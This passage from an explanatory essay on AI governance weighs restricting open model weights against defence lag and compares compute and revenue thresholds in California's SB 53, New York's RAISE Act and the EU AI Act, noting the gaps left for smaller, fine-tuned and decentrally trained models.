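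Other defences can't improve so quickly. If a hospital needs a year to replace its old equipment and attackers need six months to get a suitable model, the hospital is exposed for at least six months. Protection against new pathogens would take even longer. For dangers like these, restricting access may be worthwhile even if the restriction eventually fails, because fewer people could do harm in the meantime.

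Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to start a pandemic. If 10,000 people have access, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would do so. If ten million have access, it is almost certain that at least one would. A restriction is therefore still far better than none, even if a few hundred people get around it.

The sensible policy therefore depends on the capability. If defenders can finish their work within the lag, open release does limited damage and gives small actors a useful tool. Otherwise, the case for withholding weights is strong, but withholding works only if every developer that could publish them takes part, as in the weakest-link problem.

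### Where the law draws the line

Laws on frontier AI mostly don't apply to small developers. Coverage depends on the computing power used to train a model and, under some laws, also on the developer's revenue.

| Law | Computing threshold | Developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
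| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | The main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum revenue |

Computing power is a convenient measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. A revenue threshold protects new companies from costs that an established company would hardly notice. This protection matters even more for outside audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, because an audit could take up much of a ten-person company's budget. New York also exempts universities that do academic research.

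California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the main objection in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He said a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still relies on size, but it requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

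Capable models already fall below these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the American ones. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold, but it scored 126 on the index, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Even GPT-5 would be below the American thresholds, based on a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, which partly solves the problem.

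The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 leaves a different gap, because the law requires a published safety framework only from companies that earn more than $500 million a year. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could spend long before its revenue reached the threshold. The start-up would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

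People who modify someone else's model are also mostly exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. *Local AI Governance* adds that regulators can't see what people do with models on their own computers. Its proposals include ways to trace the content that such models produce and legal protection for developers who follow good practices. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models hasn't so far included open ones.

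Decentralised training may eventually cause more trouble. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres suit regulators because they are easy to find and few organisations own them. Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the computing power in the European threshold, but a network like Folding@home could exceed that threshold. The authorities would then have to decide which of hundreds of participants in different countries was the developer. A company that organises the network would be the obvious choice, as Pluralis would have been, but a later project might have no such company.

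Lower thresholds would cover more of these models, but also more harmless ones. At the same price per chip, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million in computing, which many start-ups could afford. Legislators could instead require a cheap test for specific dangerous abilities before anyone publishes a model's weights, and reserve the expensive duties for models that fail it. That would spare most small developers, though it wouldn't stop a company in a country without such a law from publishing a dangerous model.
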